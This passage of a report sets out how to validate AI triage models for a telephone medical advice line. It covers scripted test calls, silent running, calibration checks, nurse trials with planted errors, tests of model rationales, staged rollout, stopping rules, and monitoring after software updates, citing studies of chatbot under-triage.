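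Whether the model obtains the fact that changes the disposition matters more than how many facts it collects. The two Dutch scripts about the vomiting boy, who had fallen in only one of them, are a good pattern for test cases. A model must ask about a fall to get both right. Sending both boys to a doctor would catch the emergency only through caution, and keeping both at home would miss it.

Trained actors can repeat scripted calls consistently, for both the model and the service's nurses. Ordinary people should also take part, because they will misunderstand questions in ways that an actor would not. The callers should include parents of babies, people who speak through an interpreter, and people who have to answer "I don't know". After each call, the researchers should ask what the caller intends to do. The triage has failed if a caller is correctly told to be seen today but plans to wait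 until Monday.

### Silent running on live calls

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care. *Artificial intelligence in context* adds that silent evaluation can help a service choose risk thresholds, test how the system fits into the workflow and check fairness locally. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that there is no formal guidance for the method. An international project called CANAIRI is writing some.

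*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS system whose output radiologists could not see at first. Results from this stage helped its operators choose settings and prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends checking results by subgroup during this stage, and testing the system with deliberately difficult inputs before the next one. For an advice line, these would include crying in the background, a bad connection and a caller who changes their story.

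Silent running also exposes practical faults. A silent run at full volume would have shown that the Copenhagen trial's servers were too small.

A service should also set its referral threshold using one period of silent running and test it on a later one. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked psychiatric cases by urgency in much the same way and differed mainly in their thresholds between urgency levels. Adjusting those thresholds for each chatbot improved accuracy without lowering emergency sensitivity, though the researchers tested the adjustment on new messages about the same cases.

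Silent running can also show whether the model's probabilities are accurate near a 2% threshold. Among 10,000 callers whom the model rates at 2%, about 200 should have emergencies, and chance alone would rarely move the number outside 173 to 227. If 400 have emergencies, the model would keep people at home whose risk is twice what the service had decided to accept.

The service should decide beforehand what to do if a silent model flags an emergency that the nurse has missed. It could ask a separate clinician to review, within about an hour, any call on which the model and the nurse differ widely, and to ring the caller back if necessary. The service would have to analyse those calls separately, because the model's output could have affected the caller's care. Without such a review, a caller could die of an emergency that the model had flagged, and the service might not find out until months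 later.

### Confidence scores as warnings

Silent running can also show whether a model's confidence is lower on the calls it gets wrong. If so, nurses could concentrate on the low-confidence calls instead of searching nearly a thousand calls for one missed emergency.

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, and in 95.6% of their answers overall. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 misses would still have had high ratings about 36% of the time (0.956^23). The ratings were therefore useless as a warning, but there is no evidence that the chatbots were more confident in these errors than in their other answers.

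Zhu and colleagues used a finer measure of confidence, the probability each model gave to its chosen urgency level. They compared correct answers with severe under-triage, which they defined as choosing one of the two least urgent of five levels for a patient whom hospital staff had placed in one of the two most urgent. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these errors, so the problem may not affect every model.

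Lower average confidence on missed emergencies isn't enough to make a useful warning. Suppose a model rates 88,300 calls as non-urgent, including 100 emergencies, and a warning flags the 5% of these calls in which the model is least confident. If confidence were unrelated to mistakes, the warning would flag about 4,400 calls, including five of the emergencies. A warning that flagged 50 of the emergencies would be useful. Evaluators can measure this during silent running by comparing the share of missed emergencies flagged with the share of all calls rated non-urgent that are flagged.

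Disagreement between two models may also signal an error. Zhou and Li paired their models and referred a message to a person for review whenever the two disagreed, which happened for 32% to 43% of messages. When the models agreed, they were correct only 54% to 60% of the time. Agreement on self-care was fairly reliable, but models that agreed a patient needed urgent review were correct about a quarter of the time. A service that used this method would therefore still miss many errors.

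### Nurses, planted errors and rationales

Validation also needs a trial of how nurses respond to the model, which silent running cannot show. Some nurses would work alone, some would see the model's disposition, and some would see the disposition with its rationale. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* suggests comparing changes in decisions, review time, additional investigations and consequential errors. For triage, the main result should be the share of emergencies missed, reported alongside unneeded referrals.

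Tests of whether clinicians catch the model's errors should use simulated calls, because some of the recommendations have to be wrong and planting an error in a real call would endanger the caller. The errors should be ones the model made in earlier stages of validation, since invented ones may be easier to notice.

To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 40% and 60% of errors, the trial needs about 97 errors in each group, and more once the analysis allows for each nurse handling several. At a realistic rate of one missed emergency per 1,000 calls, this would take 97,000 calls per group. Raising the rate to one in 20 reduces this to 1,940 calls, but nurses who meet errors that often will stay more alert than they would at work. The trial will therefore probably overestimate how many errors nurses catch, so a poor result at this stage is a strong reason to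 stop.

The calls should also include many correct urgent recommendations, so the service can measure how often nurses wrongly lower their urgency. A service that counts only planted errors could choose the display that makes nurses distrust all the model's recommendations.

#### Three tests of a rationale

The first test is whether the call supports the model's rationale. Reviewers would split each rationale into separate claims and check each one against the recording. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with explanations that models wrote for patients, and found that the conversations supported between 31% and 66% of the clinical claims, with GPT-5.6 scoring highest. A model could raise this score by claiming very little, so Zhu and colleagues also measured the share of important information that the explanations included, which ranged from 27% to 56%.

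Reviewers should count false reassurance separately from other errors. Recording "no trouble passing urine" when nobody asked the caller is far more dangerous than recording the wrong age, and it should count as an error even if it is true.

Agreement between the rationale and the disposition is harder to interpret. To measure it, nurses could read the rationale with the disposition hidden and say which disposition they would expect. Their answers should match the model's when its recommendation is correct, but a mismatch can be helpful when the recommendation is wrong because it warns the nurse. The match rates for correct and wrong recommendations should therefore never be averaged together. Many of the psychiatric misses would have passed a simple test of agreement, because the chatbots often noted that the patient was deteriorating badly but justified waiting 24 to 48 hours by citing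 the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence.

The most important test is whether nurses catch more planted errors when they see the rationale than when they see the disposition alone, without rejecting more correct advice. A rationale can be accurate and agree with the disposition yet make no difference to nurses' decisions, or make them worse. If it doesn't help, the service should remove it or try something easier to check, such as a list of the protocol questions the system answered "no". The service can also test whether a rationale is faithful by deleting the findings it cites and checking whether the disposition changes, but even a faithful rationale won't help catch errors if nurses don't use it.

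### A controlled rollout

*AI as an intervention* treats silent running as a step towards randomised trials, because only a comparison of outcomes can show that a model improves care. An advice line could introduce the model to one team or centre at a time, in random order. Randomising individual calls would be simpler, but nurses might apply what they learned from the model to calls handled without it, as the Copenhagen researchers suspected their dispatchers had done.

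The model should first handle the calls for which the evidence is strongest, probably those about adults with common complaints, and a nurse should review every disposition. The service would add other groups of patients once the results for each group support doing so.

A trial to show that the model does no harm needs to be large. Suppose the service misses 5% of emergencies both with and without the model. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of two percentage points, the trial needs about 1,470 emergencies in each group. If 2% of calls are emergencies, that is roughly 147,000 calls in total, and more if the trial randomises whole teams. NHS 111 receives that many calls in three days, but a small regional line might need years and should run the trial jointly with other services.

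The service also needs a rule for stopping early. A single death should trigger an investigation, but it cannot show that the model made the service less safe, since nurses miss emergencies too. Suppose nurses alone make one severe under-triage error per 10,000 calls. If the model did not change that rate, the service would expect five errors in the first 50,000 calls and would see ten or more by chance only about 3% of the time. Ten would be a reasonable point to pause. People who did not build or buy the model should count the errors.

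### Monitoring and software updates

Vainio and colleagues identified 13 indicators for telephone triage, including waiting times, call duration, the accuracy of decisions, whether patients follow the advice, and later hospital admissions. Waiting times are available the same day but reveal little about missed emergencies. Those show up in data on admissions and deaths, which arrive late and only after someone links the records, so a service that tracks only the quick indicators will see the model's savings long before it can detect the model's mistakes.

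Nurses may also become less vigilant once the model has been right for months. The service can measure this by continuing to mix scripted calls with known errors into the nurses' ordinary work, with their general consent. Thirty such calls a month would measure the catch rate with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is enough to notice a fall from 60% to 20%.

A software update can undo earlier results. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from four families.

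| Family | Change in overall accuracy | Change in emergency sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −5.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Gemini Pro | +25.0 points | −3.6 points |
| GPT-5 | −2.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Grok | +6.8 points | +4.2 points |

The newer Gemini model was 25 percentage points more accurate overall but 3.6 points worse at recognising emergencies. That drop amounts to one of the 28 emergency vignettes, so the results don't establish that the update made the model less safe, or that the model is safe. A supplier could still honestly advertise the 25-point gain in overall accuracy.

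The service should fix the model's version by contract and treat any change to the model, prompt, speech recognition or protocol as a new model. After each change, it would repeat the tests on past and scripted calls, then run the new version silently alongside the old one. The panel could start with the calls on which the two versions differ. If they differ on 3% of 15,000 calls, the panel would have 450 to review, which is enough to show which version is better but not how many emergencies both miss.

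A supplier may also withdraw a version. In August 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues could not repeat six of their missing trials because the platform they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4, which they had tested in March. A service in that position would have to accept an untested replacement or manage without a model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models. Nurses should regularly take calls without the model, so that the service can still handle calls if it switches the model off on a busy night.
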